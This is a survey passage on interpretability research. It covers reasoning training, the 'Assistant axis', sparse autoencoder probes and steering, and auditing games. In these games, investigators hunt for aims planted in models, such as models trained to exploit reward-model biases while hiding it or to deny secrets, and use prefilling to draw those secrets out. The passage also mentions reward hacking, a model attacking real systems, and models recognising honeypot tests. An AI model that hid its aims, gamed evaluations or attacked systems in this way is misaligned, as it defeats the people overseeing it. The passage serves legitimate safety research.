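Developers can turn a base model into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own attempts reach the right answer, or through distillation, which trains it to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) studied what each method adds. The project grew out of the observation that a base model could backtrack fairly well once someone supplied the word "Wait".

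The researchers used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction that makes the base model write such a sentence. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Whenever the two models disagree about the next word, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step comes next, and the hybrid steers the base model towards it. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

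share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

On a set of school maths problems, for example, one base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. The hybrid closed 26 points of the 27.7-point gap between the base and reasoning models, or about 94%. On two harder sets, it closed about 60% and 49% of the gap.

Across all three sets, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for four models trained only with reinforcement learning, and about 11% for five models that had learned partly or entirely by imitation. The reinforcement-learning hybrids needed steering on only about 5–12% of words. Two of these hybrids performed worse than the base model when the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones, so an arbitrary disturbance can't explain the gains.

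Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches new skills. The evidence is stronger for reinforcement learning, because a hybrid that does well shows that the base model can carry out the steps. When a hybrid does badly, the base model may lack the skills, but the researchers acknowledge that they may have failed to find the right directions. The tests covered only maths, and all four reinforcement-learning models came from one project and started from one family of base models.

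Developers also train base models to play the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 other roles, averaged the activations for each role, and found the direction along which the roles differed most. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and roles such as evaluators and consultants were at the other. The ordinary Assistant was close to the consultants' end. The roles' positions were similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92 between each pair of models.

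Part of this structure exists before a model learns to be an Assistant. When the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant end, the models wrote more often as therapists or consultants and less often about religious or spiritual purposes. Training seems to build the Assistant partly out of helpful human characters that the base model already represents.

A model can also drift out of character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Distance from the Assistant predicted harmful replies only moderately, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

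To limit the drift, the researchers set a floor, τ, on how far an activation h could fall along the Assistant direction v, which has length 1:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the floor is 2 and the projection h · v is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5v and raises the projection to 2. It leaves a projection of 3 unchanged. The researchers tested this on prompts that try to make a model break its rules by giving it a suitable character to play. Applying the floor to two models reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings using the same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

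### Can people learn what a model knows?

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero had learned ideas that strong human players lacked, and whether people could learn them.

The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that corresponded to plans, using positions where an earlier and a later version of the program chose different moves. They kept a direction only if examples of the plan helped another AI system that hadn't already learned it. The direction also had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than on human games, which suggested that the plan was new to people.

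Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas. They studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a square where a pawn would attack it, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move tempted the opponent to advance the pawn, which left a weakness near the king. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". On puzzles based on this idea, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

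All four players improved, but each was given only 12 or 16 puzzles at a time, so the gains amounted to just one to five more correct answers. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help. But the scores may also understate what the players learned. A move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their comments before choosing another.

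### How the questions arose and how far the answers extend

The researchers came to their questions in different ways, and some of the answers have had much wider testing than others.

| Question | How it arose | Where researchers have tested the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a model plan its rhymes? | Two alternatives, studied while trying a new tool on many tasks | Claude 3.5 Haiku; several other teams tested open models, with mixed results |
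| Does it register unknown names? | A clear contrast, followed by a search for matching features | Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1; another team found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Why does a harmful statement cause wrong answers? | A puzzling behaviour with three possible causes | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| What does reasoning training add? | Exploration that led to a hypothesis | Nine pairs of models, by one team |
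| What is the Assistant? | Exploration that led to a direction to test | Three open models, by one team |
| Can people learn from AlphaZero? | A broad goal, with the ideas left open | AlphaZero, with four players |

The study of harmful statements had the most precise question, but nobody has yet shown that its answer applies to another model. The exploratory studies of reasoning and the Assistant cover more models.

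Exploration also contributed to some of the more focused studies. Google DeepMind lists planning and the recognition of names among the unexpected discoveries made with interpretability tools. After Anthropic described planning in Claude, other teams could look for it with methods that take less compute. Ma and Rui needed only probes and activation patching, so they could test more than ten models without training a transcoder for each.

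## Which tools give the right answer when it can be checked?

To learn which tools find the right answer, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. The investigation into why Mythos 5 attacked real systems can't be used for this, because nobody can look up the true reason. Researchers can instead label texts for a concept, such as harmful intent, and see which tool detects it best, or train a behaviour into a model and see who finds it.

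### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the negative results that led their team at Google DeepMind to put less work into sparse autoencoders. They chose to test the autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts because anyone could describe that task without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if an autoencoder had learned the concepts Gemma 2 9B uses, a probe reading only a few of its features should pick up what makes a request harmful and ignore accidental patterns in the training examples. That probe should then handle unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activations.

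The researchers trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to make a model break its rules, and the jailbreaks in the test were not in the training data. Other prompts put dangerous text inside a harmless task, such as repeating it in capital letters, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting alarming words.

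The researchers measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that read a single feature couldn't even fit the training examples. Probes that read about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

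Part of the problem is that an autoencoder leaves out some of the information in the activations. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the real activations. That difference is large near the top of the scale, because a probe that scores 0.999 misranks about one pair of prompts in 1,000, compared with about one in 20 for a probe that scores 0.95.

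Smith and colleagues now doubt that their prediction was sound. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and if it isn't, even a perfect dictionary wouldn't help a probe that reads only a few features. They don't put much weight on any one failure, but they worry that so few studies have found tasks where autoencoders beat simple methods. Such tasks should be easy to find if autoencoders were a big step forward.

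The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. Early on, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that all their harmful examples were instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the result slightly understates the autoencoder's contribution.

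### Probes on 113 tasks

A single task might happen to suit linear probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. To build a feature probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a classifier on those features. They compared it with five standard methods that use the raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and a small neural network.

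Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether having feature probes as well as older methods improves results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on a separate set of examples and scored only that one on the final test. If they had picked methods by their final test scores, every extra method would have seemed to help, even if it added only luck. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Feature probes brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

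In one of these failures, a feature's label was too broad. The feature seemed to represent mentions of living rooms, and it scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. It scored only 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for feature probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that a weak baseline could produce such a result. When both kinds of probe read only the last word's activations, feature probes won on 2.2% of tasks. They won on 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text while the baseline still read only the last word. Once the researchers gave the baseline a good way to read the whole text too, the feature probes' share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that they were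 "initially tricked by promising results" several times, and that the gains disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

The result was similar when they used features to look for mistakes in datasets. A feature for ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models then voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from about a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression flagged the same kind of mistake. But the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because it was formed without the wrong labels.

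### Steering towards 500 concepts

A tool that detects a concept well may still be bad at changing a model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from labels that a language model had written for sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, the researchers generated 144 example texts, half of them containing it, and most methods could learn from these texts.

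The autoencoder had learned its features without labeled examples, so the researchers used the feature whose label named the concept. In a second version, they used the 144 examples to choose the feature that detected the concept best. The detection test included difficult texts that used a related word in another sense. If the concept were river banks, such a text might mention a bank that lends money.

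In the steering test, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. An answer that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall, so a model can't do well by repeating the concept and ignoring the instruction.

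| Method | Detection (AUROC, 0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
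| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The autoencoder scored 0.247 lower than the difference-of-means direction at detection. The gap fell to 0.025 when the researchers used examples instead of labels to choose the autoencoder's features, so most of the original gap came from bad labels. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering, where prompting scored more than five times as high as the autoencoder.

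The linear probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst tools for steering. A direction can separate two groups of texts without having much influence on what the model writes. Counting words in the texts, without using the model at all, worked about as well for detection as the autoencoder's best features, so the test provides little evidence about how well the tools detect subtle concepts.

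Prompting has an advantage in this comparison because developers train models to follow prompts. Someone who only wants a model to mention baseball can just ask. Steering is more useful when asking would distort the experiment. For example, if Anthropic's researchers had told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a honeypot was not a test, that might have made the model more likely to treat it as one.

### Would better labels help?

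Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels also weakened the autoencoder's steering. They relabelled features using the tags that people add to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature could be labelled "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. For several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

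Selecting features for their effect on the model's output made only a modest difference to the result. Features chosen just for matching the tags still steered surprisingly well, so a good description of when a feature is active was often a fair guide to what it does.

This is a real improvement, but on an easier test. AxBench tested every method on every concept in a fixed list. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that the dictionary represented well, but their LoRA figure comes from the original list. Their result shows that some features steer well, but if a researcher needs one particular concept, the dictionary may have no good feature for it. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

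Sparse autoencoders could often miss features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data that the researchers built from known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data.

### Personal data and single neurons

Feature probes did help in one practical case. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues, from Goodfire and the Japanese company Rakuten, trained probes to find personal data, such as names and addresses, in customers' messages. For privacy reasons, they trained on synthetic messages rather than real ones. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features generalized to real messages better than probes that used raw activations.

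Google DeepMind had hoped to see this with harmful requests. The results may differ because a name or a telephone number is much more clear-cut than harmful intent. Smith and colleagues had noticed that earlier successes also tended to involve simple concepts, such as whether a piece of code contains a regular expression, a formula for searching text. Kantamneni's group tested far more tasks, so their result better predicts what will happen on a new one. Still, a team whose training data differ from its real data could reasonably try both.

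Researchers can also use neurons instead of an autoencoder. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the model's activations. The neuron's activation can therefore serve as a detector and its vector as a steering direction, without any training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the words that the Jacobian lens lists for their vectors.

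These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods. They seem most useful when researchers know what they are looking for but have no examples of it yet. With a few hundred labelled examples, training a probe is probably better.

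Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, the same distinction the Eiffel Tower experiment raised.

### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* (2025), a defence of sparse autoencoders, offers a way to reconcile the good and bad results. It argues that the negative results all come from tasks where researchers already know the concept, such as probing and steering. It also argues that autoencoders are most powerful when the concept is unknown, for example when researchers want to find out what biases a model's decisions or which details of a medical record predict an illness.

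Much of the evidence fits, including the discovery of the fakery features in Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's team wasn't looking for question marks and doubts it would have noticed them with linear probes alone. When the concept is known, a probe is usually enough. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking quickly enough to monitor models as they work. Reward hacking is when a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

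But simple methods can find unknown concepts too. In Kantamneni and colleagues' dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that separated the two groups responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers later found the same clue by running their linear probe on millions of words of ordinary text and reading the passages where it scored highest. Kempf and colleagues similarly found that a language model could describe how two models differ about as well as an autoencoder could.

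The autoencoder does have an advantage in such a search because it can list several clues separately, while a linear probe combines them all into one score. Researchers can also look up features that others have already labelled. But the list may be missing most of what matters, so the absence of a feature is not much reassurance.

### A game with a planted aim

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whole investigations instead of single tools. One group planted an aim in a model, and four other teams tried to find out what it was.

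The model was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic later used to test natural language autoencoders. It had learned to exploit 47 of the 52 reward-model biases described in a fictional study, and to hide this. Its planted aim was to do whatever reward models would rate highly, even if users wouldn't want it. It also began to exploit the other five biases, which it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

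Each team had three days and knew only that the model behaved in some concerning way. Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, which is roughly what outsiders can do with a commercial model.

The three teams with more access found the aim, and the fourth did not. The successful teams tried to provoke odd answers, searched the training data for anything that might explain them, and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active. Some of the features concerned biases in reward models, and the training data contained the documents about the fictional study.

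The fourth team lacked both the model's internals and its training data, so this result doesn't show that the teams needed white-box tools. Either gap could explain the result, and there is good reason to think that the missing data explains much of it. In follow-up experiments by researchers who already knew the answer, an ordinary semantic search, which finds passages with a similar meaning to a query, also worked well for finding the relevant documents. The AI agents that later investigated the same model often needed only the early training data to find the study.

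Even the autoencoder's success may have come partly from searching the training data. If researchers label a feature using texts from that data, the feature may lead them to the document that reveals the secret. The agents that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues equipped with natural language autoencoders are better evidence for a white-box tool, because they could succeed without access to the training data.

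### Secrets that a model denies

Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues (2025) planted smaller secrets in models to compare many tools directly. One model gave hints about a secret word but never wrote the word itself. Another gave answers that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess each secret using one tool at a time.

Prefilling was the most effective method overall. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped the auditor, though usually less. Prefilling probably worked best because the models had learned to deny the secret when asked about it. If the answer already begins "My secret word is", the model is past the point where it would normally deny it.

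Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects, but the models often still contain the facts. These are secrets that no researcher planted, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses them to test the same tools. To guard against the search problem from the auditing game, the researchers added nothing about censored subjects to the autoencoder's training texts, and they removed passages with sensitive keywords from the texts they used to label its features. When someone asked the model about symbols used to remember 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, two features related to protests were active during its reply. The question never mentioned a protest, so the model must have made the connection itself.

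### Models that answer questions about activations

The tools described so far give investigators a list of words or features to interpret. Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call activation oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as "What word is the model hiding?" An investigator can ask an oracle about a specific thing, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes whatever helps to rebuild an activation.

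The researchers replace some of the words in the oracle's prompt with the activations, add a question, and train the oracle to answer correctly. They choose tasks where the original text determines the correct answer. In some, the model under study has received an instruction, and the oracle must answer questions about that instruction from the activations alone. In others, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text. It also learns to predict the words around the point where the activations came from. This last task needs no labels, so the researchers can make as many examples as they like from ordinary text.

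The oracles could also report information that developers had added to a model by fine-tuning, even when it appeared nowhere in the prompt and the oracles had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. In a comparison with existing methods on four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other white-box method on all four and the best method of any kind on three.

Vincent Huang, Dami Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, wanted answers that people could check more easily. In their Predictive Concept Decoders (2025), an encoder turns a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder, which is a language model, answers questions using only that list. The encoder and decoder first train together on ordinary text, where the decoder uses the list to predict what comes next. They then train on questions about the model.

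These decoders can detect jailbreaks, reveal when a model has used a secret hint, and report what the model has inferred about a user. If a decoder answers that the model relied on a hint, an investigator can check whether any concepts on the decoder's list concern hints. If none do, the decoder may have guessed. An activation oracle has no such list, so the investigator has to check its answer another way, for example by removing the hint and rerunning the model.

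### Tools in the hands of an investigator

A tool that works well by itself may not help an investigation. To test this, Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and the researchers measure how often it finds the behaviour.

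Several tools that did well in separate tests failed to make the agent more successful, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. An agent can fail to decide when to use a tool, to recognise the useful part of a noisy result, or to turn that part into a hypothesis. The most effective tools had another language model write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box ones.

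Whether white-box tools are worth using depends on the task. Prompting is hard to beat for changing what a model writes. For detecting a known concept, a linear probe was about as accurate as asking a language model, and it takes much less compute to run on large amounts of text. For uncovering a secret, the best black-box tools work by getting the model to reveal it in its output.

White-box tools are more likely to help when the model doesn't write down what investigators want to know, as with Claude Opus 4.6's apparent suspicions that it was being tested. Lindsey expects such cases to become more common. Comparisons on today's small open models could therefore understate how useful white-box tools will be for the most capable models.

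### How realistic are planted behaviours?

These comparisons will mislead investigators if planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than natural ones. In AuditBench, models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to investigate than models that learned it from examples, and stronger training against confessing made investigation harder. A natural behaviour probably wouldn't come with documents describing it, so Anthropic's auditing game may have been unusually easy for teams that could search the training data.

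Planting a behaviour can also leave unusual traces in a model. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a single subject. The difference in activations over the first few words of unrelated text was enough to reveal the subject. When they added this difference to a model's activations, it wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect. A tool that compares models before and after training could therefore do very well on planted behaviours but fail on behaviours that emerge gradually over long and varied training.

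In other respects planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers often train the models that have them to deny what they are doing. A natural behaviour may involve no secrecy. Mythos 5, for example, didn't try to conceal its attacks, but they were hard to explain, and no short description fit them. Researchers usually write a short description of a planted behaviour before they begin, so it is easy to mark an investigator's answer right or wrong.

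The investigators in these games also know that there is something to find. Suppose a tool raises an alarm for 80% of models with a hidden aim and 10% of models without one. The tool would look excellent in a test where every model has a hidden aim, but if only one model in 50 had one, about 86% of its alarms would be false. Tests also need to include models without hidden aims, so that researchers can measure how often each tool raises a false alarm.

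Natural cases with a known answer would avoid many of these problems, but they are rare. The censored Chinese models are one example, since anyone can look up the facts they withhold. Another is the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in other languages, because Anthropic's researchers found the mismatched training examples they had suspected. Developers could provide more such cases by recording which faults they have traced to a specific cause in the training data, then giving the faulty models to investigators who don't know the cause.

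## What can targeted questions miss?

Researchers can check an investigator's answer about a behaviour they planted in a model, but they cannot check most answers about natural behaviour this way. A tool can therefore mislead investigators without their noticing. Critics also argue that a series of good answers can leave out what matters most about a model.

### Good questions, wrong answers

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as a verb's tense, with models trained on tasks that didn't. Probes detected the property about equally well in both.

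Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truth apart to see which of its components matter. They told Gemma 2 9B to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. The probe's reading is then roughly a sum over features:

reading ≈ sum of fᵢ × (w · dᵢ)

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, dᵢ is its direction, and w is the probe's direction. The researchers ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, then ranked them again by how much a small change in each would shift the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

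Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Some of that gap exists because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. But it also shows that a feature's place in a probe is a poor guide to its effect on the model. One reason is that a feature can align closely with the probe and still contribute nothing if it is rarely active. When the researchers also took activity into account, removing the 16 features they picked flipped 17.6% of answers.

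Some findings would appear even in a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people while it lay in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result with BERT, an older language model. A probe could predict better than chance whether a film review was positive, even though BERT's weights were still random. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so the probe may have relied only on which words the review contained.

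To check whether a result could be due to luck, researchers can run the same analysis on randomised versions of the model. If the trained model gives a stronger result than all 20 random versions, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. For large models, researchers can use comparisons that need less computation, such as shuffling the labels.

Patching is a better test of what a model uses, because it changes the computation. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that it can mislead when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers and combines them:

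hidden numbers: h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x, and it comes entirely from h₃. Suppose researchers patch from a run where x is 5 into a run where x is 1. Copying h₁ changes nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and copying h₂ changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs. But if they patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the patch spreads the difference of 4 in h₁ equally over both. The hidden numbers go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces exactly the output for x = 5, but it does so through h₂, which the network never uses on its own.

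Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They tried to make the model prefer the wrong name and measured how much of its preference for the right one disappeared. Patching a whole layer of neurons made the preference slightly stronger. Patching one direction inside that layer removed 46.7% of it, but the figure fell to 13.5% when they took out the part of the direction that can't affect later layers. A direction in the residual stream did much better on this check, with the figure falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A figure above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. They want more evidence than a change in the output, but they don't reject patching.

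This may also explain why researchers could get a model to output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome without replacing the stored fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the model's weights. Such an edit can work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, whether or not the edited weights store the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They point out that h₃, which everyone agrees is the right answer in the small network, also fails the check. Raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction counts as disconnected. Without that part, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the suspect direction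 changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases.

Their objection shows that the check isn't decisive. But a patch can still work through a pathway that is normally inactive, which is a problem for anyone asking what the model normally does. Someone who only wants to control the model has less reason to care which pathway the patch uses.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a careful experiment may support several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true but not both. It could also check whether A is true without B, or B without A.

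The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average, they could interpret each one in 536 ways. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once tended to have fewer.

These are toy networks, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2. After finding one circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, they searched for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both got every sentence right. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of all those in either circuit.

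Both studies looked for circuits that can do the task with the rest of the network switched off, and the full network may not rely on all of them. Chen and colleagues think the circuits coexist in the normal model. They still consider each circuit meaningful, as one valid account among many. Circuits with different parts may also be similar at a more abstract level. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that models reuse components across tasks, including a direction in Gemma 2B that represents whether a subject is singular or plural in both English and Spanish.

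Méloux and colleagues suggest that several valid explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict or control the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a narrow question leaves more explanations to choose from, because every test that researchers drop can only allow more of them to survive.

However, the differences between the circuits don't matter for some narrow questions. All 85 circuits give the same output for the XOR network, so anyone who wants to predict that output can use any of them. Someone deciding which neuron to edit needs further experiments, because the neurons that matter differ from circuit to circuit. Researchers who want a full explanation need those experiments too, and would have to resolve the same uncertainty for every behaviour the model has.

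### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

Suppose a lie detector catches 95 of 100 lies collected from this year's models. Next year's models deceive people mostly by leaving things out, and the detector catches only 60 of 100 new lies. It still scores 95% on the old collection, so researchers who rerun that test can't tell that it has stopped being a good proxy for how well the detector catches current lies. They have to collect new lies to find out, which takes much more work than rerunning the old test.

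Google DeepMind recognises the danger and tells researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the real goal. But it gives little guidance on when to check, who should do it, or what result should make a team abandon the proxy.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on Anthropic's honeypots, but it often remarked that it was being tested, which gave the researchers good reason to doubt the score. They would have had much less warning if the model had recognised the tests just as often without saying so.

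The best protection is probably a second proxy that would fail for different reasons. If a model behaves well in honeypots but badly in records of real use, at least one is misleading. This works only if someone looks at both, and a team that has spent a year improving one score may not want to find out that the score no longer measures what it was meant to.

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by such scores at all. It distinguishes learning something real about a model from improving a chosen measure, and argues that improving the measure tends to become the main goal. Studying a model's internals takes extra resources that competing black-box methods don't need. Researchers may then continue only the work that beat the baseline, even if other work taught them more.

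The harmful-request experiments give some support to this, because a table of detection scores doesn't show that the sparse autoencoder exposed a flaw in the data. The post's own example is natural language autoencoders. Investigators can't trace their descriptions to particular parts of an activation, and the descriptions sometimes include things that aren't there. The post concludes that these autoencoders may provide neither understanding nor reliable safety monitoring.

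That seems too harsh, since Anthropic used the descriptions to find the training examples that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in the wrong language. DeepMind also accepts predictions drawn from an explanation as proxy tasks, so a project can succeed by understanding a behaviour without beating any other method. Whether this prevents the problem depends on what teams reward, and improved scores are easier to compare across projects than good predictions about one model.

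### What nobody thought to ask

An investigator who asks whether a model resists shutdown won't learn that it also flatters its users. Exploratory tools can help, because they sometimes turn up things nobody was looking for, such as features for fake content in Sonnet 4.5. But they show only what their dictionaries or descriptions can represent, and only in the texts someone chose to examine.

The gap matters most when researchers claim that a model lacks something, such as a hidden aim. One good experiment can reveal such an aim, but no single experiment can rule it out. To be 95% sure that a model misbehaves less than once in a million cases, researchers would need about three million tests without a failure. Those tests would also have to resemble the situations the model will face in use, and the model would have to treat them as real.

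A full explanation might catch what targeted questions miss, because researchers could list every feature in the model and confirm that none serves a deceptive purpose. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant who is otherwise optimistic about reverse engineering expects this to require "a 99.9% style bar".

An explanation has to cover nearly all of a model's performance because most of that performance comes from things that aren't dangerous. Researchers can score an explanation by replacing part of the model with the explanation's predictions and measuring how well the model still predicts text. Even GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's score, because much of it comes from basic grammar and common phrases. An explanation could therefore cover 90% of GPT-4's performance and leave out everything that makes it more capable than GPT-2.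 Another participant roughly estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

The optimistic participant replied that GPT-4's advantage probably comes from a few crucial places where the smaller model fails, so explaining those places might matter more than the overall percentage. Existing explanations fall far short on both measures. The participant's best example was an account of one attention head in GPT-2 small that explained 77% of the head's contribution, or 30–40% in a more specific version.

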